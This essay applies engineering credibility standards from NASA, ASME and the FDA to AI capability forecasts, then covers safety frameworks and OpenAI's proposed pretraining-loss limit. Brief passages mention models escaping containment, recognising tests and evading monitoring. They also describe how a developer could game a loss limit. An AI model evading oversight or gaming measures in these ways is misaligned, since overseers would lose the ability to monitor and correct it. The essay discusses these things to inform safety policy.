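# Judging AI capability forecasts by engineering standards for model credibility

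## What a capability forecast is and why its credibility matters

A capability forecast is a quantitative prediction of how well an AI model will perform, made before anyone has trained or tested that model. AI companies need these forecasts because they cannot build their largest models by trial and error. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) notes that a developer can typically afford to train such a model only once. Researchers outside these companies use forecasts to estimate when models will reach abilities that call for new safety measures.

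Engineers have a similar problem when they rely on computer models to predict whether a spacecraft will survive launch or a heart valve will last, often without being able to test the real thing first. NASA has written a standard for deciding how far to trust such models, NASA-STD-7009, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has written one for medical devices, V&V 40. Both can also be used to judge capability forecasts.

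In AI, a "model" is the trained system that answers questions or writes code, but in the engineering standards it is the calculation whose result somebody wants to trust. When the standards are applied to a capability forecast, the model being judged is the forecasting formula, and the AI system is what the formula describes.

### Training, loss and computing power

A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple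 process produces.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is the token's loss, and the loss for the whole text is the average over all its tokens. A token with a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.30, and one with a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61. Loss is also called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

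Computing power, or compute, here means the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a fuller count for six models and found that the two results differed by no more than about 10%.

Pretraining loss is a limited measure of capability because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but also calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

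### The scaling formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss or score to its size, training data or compute. The standard version comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the predicted final loss. N and D are the parameters and tokens, which the developer chooses. The other five symbols are constants that the analyst estimates from finished training runs:

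- E is the irreducible loss. Even an ideal predictor cannot know which word a writer will pick next, so some loss remains however large the model.
- A/N^a is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters. A sets its size and a sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^b is the matching penalty for training on a finite amount of text, for a finite number of steps.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For a small model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536 = 2.58. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of their own large model, Chinchilla, it gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94. The larger run takes about 4,900 times as much compute, and the typical probability the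 model gives to the correct next token rises from roughly 8% to 14%. At the floor of 1.69, that probability would be about 18%. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) explains that a straight-line scaling law is only an approximation that holds far above the floor, because returns diminish as the loss nears it.

Both examples use 20 tokens per parameter, a rule of thumb that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the same work. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers use far more tokens per parameter when they want a small model that is cheap to run.

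To make a forecast, a developer chooses a recipe (the architecture, the mix of text, and the schedule for adjusting the parameters) and trains a set of small models with it. A fitting program then searches for the five constants that bring the formula closest to the observed losses. Hoffmann and colleagues used an error measure that limits the influence of outlying runs, and started the search from many different points in case one search settled on a poor answer. Finally, the developer puts the planned model's N and D into the fitted formula to calculate L.

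An analyst can also use the formula to find the combination of N and D that gives the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. The team did this for the budget of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, and concluded that a model about a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would do better. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

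Calling this formula a "law" overstates its support. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for splitting the loss into three terms, but they fitted the exponents to data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) calls the formula easy to interpret but argues that it often fits significantly worse than alternatives and lacks theoretical support. Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), also dispute the confidence intervals of the original fit.

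### Three test cases

Capability forecasts differ a good deal in what they predict and how, so three kinds serve as test cases throughout.

| Test case | What it predicts | From what data | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss forecast | Final loss of a large training run | Smaller runs with the same recipe | A multiple of compute, often a hundredfold or more |
| Benchmark forecast | A larger model's score on a named test | Losses or scores of smaller or weaker models | A multiple of compute, or a step up to a stronger model |
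| Trend forecast | The level that the best models will reach by a given date | Results of successive frontier models, by date | Months or years |

The loss forecast is the most controlled of these, since the developer holds the recipe fixed and changes only the scale, but it can still extrapolate far beyond the models that were trained. In one of their designs, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models at nine compute budgets of up to 3 × 10^21 operations and projected to Gopher's 5.76 × 10^23, about 190 times their largest budget.

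A benchmark forecast usually adds a second curve. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes a common method, which uses the scaling formula to predict the model's loss on the correct answers to the test questions, then uses an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into a score. The curve is S-shaped because scores have a floor (guessing) and a ceiling. A small error in predicted loss can become a large error in predicted score wherever the curve is steep.

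Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that such fits often use only three to five models from a single family, and hold only for that family's way of scaling up. They instead pool published models from many developers and reduce those models' scores on standard tests to a few general measures of ability. They used this method to predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent on multi-step tasks, based only on models weaker than GPT-3.5.

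To make a trend forecast, an analyst plots the results of leading models against their release dates, fits a line and extends it. The analyst doesn't need to know how the models were trained. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes data that can be used this way. On its index of general capability, OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 159 in March 2026. Another popular measure is the time horizon published by the evaluator METR, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For a while, METR estimated that this horizon doubled every seven months.

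### Why a good fit is not enough

Many different curves can fit the same data points closely and then diverge beyond them. A close fit shows that a formula can describe the existing data. How well it predicts the next point depends on whether the conditions that produced the earlier points still hold, which cannot be determined from the fit.

OpenAI recently published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Somebody who extended the earlier trend in January 2026 would have had more than three years of data to support it, but would have underestimated the speed of progress by a factor of about seven.

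This does not refute the scaling formula, because OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and the company could have changed its methods as well as the scale between models. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell how much of the acceleration came from bigger runs and how much from better methods.

METR's time horizon had a similar break. *METR Time Horizons* reports that models from 2024 onwards fit a doubling time closer to three and a half months than seven. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 11 hours at the slower rate and about 116 hours at the faster one. Whether a break appears also depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures, but on the fourth, a single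 straight line still fit best.

Controlled experiments are safer, but they have also led to bad advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) fitted clean curves over many orders of magnitude and used them to advise that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and text should grow equally, each by a little over three times. They attributed much of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of the same learning-rate schedule for every run, regardless of length, which made training on less text look worse than it was. Although the curves fitted well, the advice left a generation of large models short of training data.

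The later work's team fitted straight lines separately to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their best results, and the lines gave different predictions for large models. Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that two of their equations contradict each other at sizes far beyond those they tested, and they expected their predictions to fail before that point.

Trend forecasts are also difficult because the way capability is measured changes over time. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Costa concludes that a forecast that gives a date is a claim about a whole system of measurement, including how one version of a test connects to the next. That seems right, and it means that a reader who sees only the fitted line misses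 the more doubtful parts of the forecast.

### What engineers mean by credibility

Engineers have separate words for the different reasons to trust a calculation. Suppose a steel beam is fixed to a wall at one end and has an instrument hanging from the other. A computer model uses the beam's dimensions, the stiffness of the steel and the weight of the instrument to calculate that the free end will sag by 4 millimetres.

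Verification means checking that the model was built and the calculation done correctly, or, as the trade magazine Machine Design puts it, "Did we solve the problem/equations correctly?" For the beam, an engineer can run the program on a simple case with an exact textbook solution and compare the answers, although a program that passes this check can still use the wrong equations.

Validation means checking a model's results against reality, for example by hanging known weights on a real beam and measuring the sag. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) ties validation to the model's intended use, so a match that is close enough for designing a bookshelf may not be close enough for designing a telescope.

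ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) defines uncertainty quantification as estimating the total uncertainty in the result from all sources of error. If the instrument might weigh 10% more than labelled and the steel might be 5% less stiff than specified, the 4 millimetres could be about 4.6.

Suppose the engineer tested weights from 10 to 50 kilograms and the model matched the measured sag every time. That range is part of the domain of validation, the conditions under which the model has agreed with measurements. At 200 kilograms the steel may bend permanently, and the model's straight-line relationship between weight and sag would then no longer hold, which the tests up to 50 kilograms would not have shown.

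These terms also apply to a loss forecast. Verification means checking that the fitting program found the best constants and that the arithmetic is right. Validation means training the large model and comparing its loss with the forecast. Uncertainty quantification means putting a range around the predicted number to account for chance differences between runs, poorly determined constants and the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape. Fitting the curve to the small runs is a separate step that NASA calls calibration, which means adjusting a model's parameters to improve agreement with data. Those runs cannot also serve as an independent test, because the analyst chose the constants to match them. A capability forecast nearly always extends beyond its domain of validation, since few people need a forecast for a model no larger or newer than those already tested.

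Credibility is the trust that all this evidence justifies for a stated use. It differs from accuracy, because a careful forecast can still be wrong and a guess can be right by luck. It also depends on the forecast's use. With the constants above, the scaling formula puts Gopher's loss at 1.99 and Chinchilla's at 1.94. An error of 0.05 would matter little to a developer who only wants to know whether a training run has gone badly wrong. It would matter much more to a developer choosing between those two designs, because it is nearly as large as the predicted difference between them.

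Both standards turn these ideas into procedures for grading the evidence on separate credibility factors. Nobody appears to have published a formal application of either one to capability forecasts. The closest work covers related topics. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) discusses NASA's standard for engineering simulations, and *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025) argues that machine-learning models in that field still need their own framework. Costa's audit has a similar aim and uses its own five questions to assess whether the evidence can support a forecast. The factor-by-factor grades that later sections give the loss, benchmark and trend forecasts are therefore an original reading of the two standards. Neither NASA nor ASME has endorsed them, and another assessor could reasonably place some of them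 a level higher or lower.

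## How the standards have fared on models without physics

Both standards were developed around models built on physical laws. The beam calculation, for example, uses equations from mechanics that engineers have tested on many other structures, so the model had some support before anyone tested that particular beam. An engineer can also work out roughly where the calculation will stop working, because handbooks list the stress at which steel bends permanently. A scaling law has neither advantage. Its constants come entirely from the training runs it describes, its shape largely does too, and the formula doesn't indicate the scale at which it will fail.

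NASA and drug regulators have already used the standards, or frameworks derived from them, on models that are partly or wholly statistical.

### Medical risk on space missions

NASA's Integrated Medical Model (IMM) estimates medical risks in spaceflight, such as the chance that an astronaut will develop a kidney stone on a six-month mission. No physical law gives these probabilities, so the model relies on historical data, cohort data and expert opinion, as Walton, Kerstman and colleagues describe in *Integrated Medical Model Verification, Validation, and Credibility*. In a Monte Carlo simulation, the program runs the same mission many times, draws medical events at random according to their estimated probabilities, and counts how often each outcome occurs.

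In 2008 the IMM team wrote a plan for checking the model's data, code and results, and updated it when NASA published its standard. An outside board reviewed the model between November 2015 and May 2016, and much of its agenda followed the standard's credibility factors. The board considered the pedigree of the inputs (where each number came from and how good the source was), verification, validation, sensitivity, operations and history of use. Pedigree matters far more for the IMM, which consists mostly of estimated illness rates, than for the beam calculation, which puts a few measured properties into established equations. The same is true of a scaling law, because the small training runs determine every constant.

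NASA's Human Research Program requires this kind of vetting for any model that could have a moderate or high impact on crew health or mission success. In *Verification, Validation and Credibility of the NASA Integrated Medical Model*, Myers, Brooker and colleagues applied a similar approach to a tool that forecasts sleep disruption. According to *How to Develop and Interpret a Credibility Assessment of Numerical Models*, the standard can encourage good coding practice and give managers more insight for their decisions. A project can gain both benefits without its predictions improving.

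*Validation of the NASA Integrated Medical Model* describes two studies in which the IMM team tested the model's predictions against the medical events on a selection of Space Shuttle and Space Station missions. This is harder than load-testing a beam. The IMM's inputs include medical data from space flight, so a mission is an independent test only if the team did not use its records to set the probabilities. Predictions of rare events are also hard to test. Suppose the model gives a condition a 2% chance per mission, and it occurs on none of 30 missions. That would happen about 55% of the time if the model were right and about 16% of the time if the true chance were 6%, so 30 missions could not rule out a threefold error.

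A loss forecast is easier to check in this respect because the developer measures the finished model's loss precisely. One large run therefore provides much more information than one mission on which nobody fell ill.

The more serious difficulty is that a model may be used far outside the conditions its data cover. NASA has since built a successor to the IMM called IMPACT, which estimates the frequency and consequences of medical conditions on exploration missions. In *IMPACT Real World System Validation*, Boley, Hilmers and colleagues report testing it against data from the Space Station and the Shuttle. Both stayed close to Earth, where a sick astronaut can return home fairly quickly. Even good agreement with those data would not show how well the tool works for a crew months away from a hospital. A forecaster who fits a curve to today's AI models and extends it to a model a hundred times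 larger has much the same problem.

Models based on physics can also be hard to check outside the conditions in which they were tested. Gallob, Ivanoff and colleagues scored two computer models of the human body on eight factors from NASA's standard. Both models use the finite element method, which divides the body into small pieces and solves mechanical equations for each one. Analysts use them to assess the risk of injury to astronauts in spacesuits, but the procedures for checking them in altered gravity are limited. The difference between a physical model and a fitted curve is therefore one of degree. An engineer has more reason to trust a result outside the tested range if it comes from tested equations than if it depends mainly on a pattern continuing.

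### From medical devices to drugs

V&V 40 has spread further than NASA's standard, mostly through drug regulation. Pharmacokinetic models predict how much of a drug will be in the body at each moment after a dose. Physiologically based models, which are one kind, represent organs as compartments connected by blood flow. Their equations track where the drug goes, but analysts have to estimate many of the parameters from experiments, so these models fall between a calculation from physics, such as the load on a beam, and a curve fitted to data. In *Consideration of a Credibility Assessment Framework in Model-Informed Drug Development* (2020), Kuemmel and colleagues applied the V&V 40 approach to physiologically based models and suggested that it might suit other kinds of drug model.

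The V&V 40 factors, listed in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slides on pharmacokinetic models, do not all carry over equally well to models without physics. Some concern the errors that arise when a computer solves equations in small steps. A scaling law has no such errors because it is a short formula, although the program that fits its constants can still settle on poor ones. Other factors carry over directly, such as whether the model has the right form, how many test samples there are and how widely they range, and whether the validation is relevant to the context of use (the exact role of the model's result in answering a question).

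Regulators have since adopted the general approach for a much wider range of models. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on common rules, completed its M15 guideline in January 2026. The European Medicines Agency's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect on 23 July. In the US, the FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026) announced the same text in June as final but nonbinding guidance.

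The guideline cites V&V 40 as the source of some of its concepts. Its scope includes agent-based models, models of disease progression and machine learning. It also includes model-based meta-analysis, in which analysts pool the results of many trials and fit a curve to them, such as response against dose. This closely resembles a benchmark forecast that pools published models from many developers. In both cases the analyst did not design the experiments and has to consider whether they are comparable.

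Under M15, a drug developer first states the question that the model is meant to help answer, then describes the context of use. The developer rates model influence (the weight of the model's result relative to other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision as low, medium or high. Together, these ratings give the model risk, which determines how demanding the checks must be. The developer must justify every rating in writing.

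M15 also rates model impact, which is how far the proposed approach departs from what regulators normally expect. Developers should define their technical criteria in advance and explain how these fit the model risk. For a loss forecast, this would mean stating before the large run how big an error would count as failure. Doing so takes almost no effort and prevents a forecaster from deciding afterwards that a miss was close enough.

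### The FDA's version for AI models

In January 2025 the FDA published a draft framework specifically for AI models, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers models that produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The AI model is what is being assessed here, so it corresponds to the forecasting formula, not to the AI system whose abilities the formula predicts.

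The process has seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Write a plan for establishing credibility.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

The FDA gives two invented examples to explain the risk assessment. In one, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides which trial participants may go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the other, an AI system uses images to check the volume in every vial of Drug B. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch independently, so the model's influence is low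 and the model risk is medium.

The FDA acknowledges that ASME developed V&V 40 for physics-based models, and says that it adopted the high-level concepts behind the first three steps (the question, the context of use and the model risk). Those steps concern the decision and the model's part in it, so it matters little whether the model contains any physics. For the fourth step, the FDA wrote a new list of evidence suited to models that learn from data.

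Following that list, developers describe where the data came from, why those data are relevant and reliable, and how they trained the model. They then test the finished model on data independent of those used to build it, perhaps from a different clinical trial or health system, and give confidence intervals for every measure of performance. AI researchers often call the data they use to choose between versions of a model "validation" data. The FDA calls them tuning data and counts them as part of development. By the same reasoning, a training run that helped a forecaster choose between two curves is part of developing the forecast.

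The FDA also warns about data drift, where a model's inputs come to differ from the data it was trained on. It recommends continued monitoring and repeating some checks after a significant change. That advice seems even more important for trend forecasts. Anyone who graded a forecast based on METR's seven-month doubling time would have needed to grade it again once newer models turned out to be improving faster.

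A model that falls short at the seventh step may still be useful. The developer can add other evidence so that less depends on the model, make the checks more rigorous or add data, add controls to reduce the risk, or change the modelling approach. If none of this is enough, the developer rejects or revises the context of use. These options are probably the most useful part of the framework for capability forecasts, because several are available even when nobody can improve the forecast.

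The framework is still a draft. The FDA lists it as "Draft Level 1 Guidance" and "Not for implementation", and its drug centre's overview page, *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, also calls it a draft. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the departures of the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, had raised questions about the future of the agency's AI plans. The delay matters less because M15 is final and covers machine learning, but M15 is deliberately general and does not replace the FDA's detailed list.

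### Objections to the standards themselves

The engineer Barna Szabó and colleagues argue that, even for physical models, the standards wrongly grade the process behind a model instead of its accuracy. Szabó co-founded a company that sells simulation software, so he has a commercial interest in the debate, but the point is fair. A team could document its scaling law thoroughly, invite outside reviewers and study every source of uncertainty, and still predict the final loss badly.

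Defenders of the standards can reply that the assessment does consider accuracy. Validation compares predictions with measurements, and the FDA wants developers to report how well predictions agree with independent data. The process matters most when those measurements do not exist yet, as is usual for a forecast. This reply works only if the assessor reports the measured error beside the grade. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether a high validation grade means that the team made a careful comparison or that the predictions matched the measurements well.

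To find out whether models with higher grades predict better, someone would have to grade a fair number of models before their results came in, then compare the grades with the prediction errors. The IMM alone can't answer the question, however well its predictions matched the missions, because a single model doesn't allow a comparison between high and low grades. Without that comparison, a high grade is best read as a sign that people have checked for the known ways a model can go wrong, not as a probability that the forecast is right.

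Grades also depend on who assigns them. The FDA accepts that assessing model risk takes expertise and judgment. In its own example, it rates the risk for the vials of Drug B as medium because the consequence is high and the influence low. M15 descends from the same standard, but when the two ratings differ, it allows whichever carries more weight to determine the result, so an assessor could reasonably rate the same case high. NASA's standard grades each credibility factor on a scale from level 0 to level 4. These levels only rank the evidence, so the step from level 1 to level 2 need not be as large as the step from 3 to 4, and an average across factors has no clear meaning.

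Written justifications and outside boards like the IMM's make it easier to see why two assessors disagree, though they cannot guarantee agreement. It seems sensible to ignore a one-level difference between two forecasts unless the reasons behind it are strong. A difference of two or three levels is harder to attribute to the assessors' personal judgment.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz made a more radical objection in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They argued that nobody can validate a model of a natural system, in the sense of establishing that it is true, because such systems are open, meaning that outside influences act on them and scientists never know all the relevant conditions. Different models can produce the same output, and two errors within one model can cancel out. A match with past observations therefore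 supports a model without proving it, and the match may end when conditions change. The three thought models were most useful for testing ideas and showing where more research was needed.

Engineers can accept nearly all of this, since they only ask whether a model is good enough for a particular job. But the argument about open systems still matters, and how much it matters differs greatly across the three test cases. A developer making a loss forecast comes close to closing the system by fixing the recipe and changing only the scale. The argument applies more strongly to a benchmark forecast, particularly one that pools models that many companies trained in different ways. A trend forecast deals with a system about as open as any can be, because the trend depends on investment, new methods, chip supply and the choice of tests, none of which the forecaster controls. Even a long run of successful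 predictions would give only limited support to the next one.

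## Which decisions rest on capability forecasts and what a wrong one would cost

The harm a weak forecast can do depends on how people use it. An analyst who misjudges next year's models in a blog post does little harm, but an AI company that schedules its safety tests by the same trend line could deploy a dangerous model without knowing it. For this reason, NASA and ASME both start from the decision and ask for more evidence when more depends on the engineering model.

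### Forecasts in safety frameworks

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will look for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks for their own rules.

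Developers need forecasts because testing a finished model can come too late. Thieves could steal a badly secured model before its release, and a model able to break out of its containment could act on its own. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe how the early versions of Anthropic's framework, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dealt with such risks:

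1. Work out how a future model could cause harm.
2. Identify precursor abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones.
3. Design tests for the precursors.
4. Try to get current models to pass those tests.
5. If a model passes, stop development or deployment until enough precautions are in place.

The procedure depends on a forecast, even though nobody has to write down a number. It assumes that the precursor ability will appear before the dangerous one, with enough time and compute between them for testers to notice. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify this assumption in general, because two abilities may share a cause and arrive together. Sometimes the order does seem safe to predict. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said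 that predicting a model's abilities before training it was "like a fun guessing game". Barnett and Thiergart also found no track record of accurate forecasts, and warned that there may be too few generations of models before the dangerous ones to establish one.

Forecasts have a more explicit role in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. Most of its thresholds describe abilities that testers can look for in a finished model, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. But Anthropic counts the threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress, and find it plausible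 that automated research accounts for much of the increase. The word "expect" allows a trend forecast to trigger the threshold before progress accelerates.

The baseline for this comparison is partly a forecast too. Anthropic compares the new rate of progress with the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI, and also with the rate it would otherwise expect. Nobody can measure that expected rate, because it describes a world in which AI did not speed up research. Small errors in it grow because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall, so doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in one year. If the true baseline were twelvefold, the threshold would be 144-fold.

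Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, and outside review of its published risk reports. All of this takes time to build, which is a good reason to act on a forecast. It also means that a forecast six months late leaves six months less to prepare.

### The proposal to limit pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tying limits on AI development partly to pretraining loss. He wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure for comparing models and setting safety standards, and published OpenAI's figures as a first step, even though they would help competitors.

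*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage, which starts from the view that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction of text. Extrapolating from recent progress, Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki does not know what those abilities will be and accepts that developers may not be testing for them yet. The post also predicts that today's methods of checking whether models behave as intended will get worse, and that models will more often recognise when they are being tested.

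Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree how to evaluate such models before anyone starts using them. Developers would also commit to common limits based on loss and other measurements, with further limits to follow. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

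A rule like this needs two forecasts. The developer must predict whether a planned run will reach 0.70, and must also predict what models will be able to do at that loss. The first is a loss forecast, the best controlled of the three test cases, and the developer can also watch the loss during training and stop early. The second is much weaker. Pachocki names no ability, which makes the forecast nearly impossible to validate because hardly any result would count as a miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. This weakens the case for 0.70 in particular but not for having some limit, since developers who cannot predict which abilities will appear have more reason to improve their monitoring first.

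The timing also depends on a trend forecast. Pachocki's window is only 0.02 wide. Successive OpenAI models would cross it in about seven weeks at the pace Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured after early 2026, or in about 11 months at the earlier pace.

Loss per token is harder to compare between companies than between one company's models, because each company splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the word "chocolate" a probability of 10%. A model that treats the word as one token has a loss of 2.30 on that token, while a model that splits it into two has the same total loss but averages 1.15 per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion. OpenAI staff replied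 that such an adjustment was not hard and that they had not made a specific proposal.

#### Gaming and incentives

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), summarised them:

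- Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, so a limit would have stopped OpenAI's GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
- A company could change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, and avoid the limit at almost no cost.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

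Anthropic competes with OpenAI and would have reached a limit on loss per token sooner. But the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with no model to sell, had raised similar objections two days earlier. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example of gaming. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some correct tokens.

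Anyone would notice that trick, but a less obvious version could still work because the limit depends on small differences in average loss. If a company made 1% of tokens 100 times less probable, the average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln(100), or about 0.046, which is more than twice the width of Pachocki's window.

Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. Auditors might still struggle to decide what counts as gaming. For example, a company could start training its models to predict several tokens at once for sound engineering reasons, and the models' loss on the standard measure might get worse as a side effect.

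These objections also affect the credibility of the forecasts. Developers collected the existing evidence about loss when they had a strong incentive to make it as low as possible, but under a limit, some would have a reason to keep it high. Even if the formula and the measurement stayed the same, the context of use would be new, and a good record in the old context would not automatically make the forecasts credible in the new one.

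Larsen and colleagues' other main worry is what they call an overhang. If a limit stops companies from training better models but not from discovering better methods, unused discoveries pile up. A rival could steal them, or a company could use them all at once when the limit ends, and capabilities would jump. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that Anthropic also raised this problem. Larsen and colleagues also think it plausible that further training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

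They still support the proposal. An overhang does net harm only if the later jump does more harm than the extra time did good, and they expect that people would notice gross cheating and amend the rule. Their judgment seems reasonable if loss is one of several limits. The case for using loss alone is much weaker, and Pachocki did not make it. The post acknowledged that loss leaves out advances after pretraining.

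Other proposals depend less on forecasts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log all their computing work and shift much of it away from improving AI. In its example, the share used to improve AI falls from 66% to 20%. Auditors can check that share without predicting what future models will be able to do, but someone still has to estimate how much the shift would slow progress. Kaplan would track three measures besides loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Testers can measure the first two directly, but only on a model that already exists.

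The same is true of delays to release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had already paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. A pause gives testers time with the real model, but it does not address the risks of creating the model or using it inside the company.

### Three decisions in NASA's matrix

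NASA combines influence and consequence in a matrix. Influence runs from 1, where the decision rests mainly on observations of the real system, to 5, where the model's result is the only information. Consequence runs from I, where a wrong decision makes no difference, to V, which includes death, permanent disability and the cancellation of a programme. A project in a red cell is a clear candidate for following the whole standard. In a yellow cell, managers and NASA's technical authority decide how much of it to follow. In a green cell, nothing critical requires following the standard.

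Most of the uses described above fall under three decisions. The ratings below are one reading of NASA's definitions, because NASA has not rated these decisions and allows projects to adjust the levels.

| Influence | I: Negligible | II: Minor | III: Moderate | IV: Significant | V: Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Controlling | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| 4: Significant | Green | Yellow | Yellow: **training settings** | Red | Red: **safety argument before training** |
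| 3: Moderate | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Red: **how often to test** |
| 2: Minor | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1: Negligible | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

#### Choosing the settings of a training run

V&V 40 begins with a question of interest, which here is what model size and amount of text will give the lowest loss for a fixed compute budget. The context of use is that the developer fits a scaling formula to small runs, uses it to rank several designs, and trains only the top-ranked one.

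The developer has no results yet for the chosen design but has plenty from smaller and earlier models built in a similar way. That matches NASA's description of influence level 4. The level would be 5 if the architecture were untried and there were no second method of prediction.

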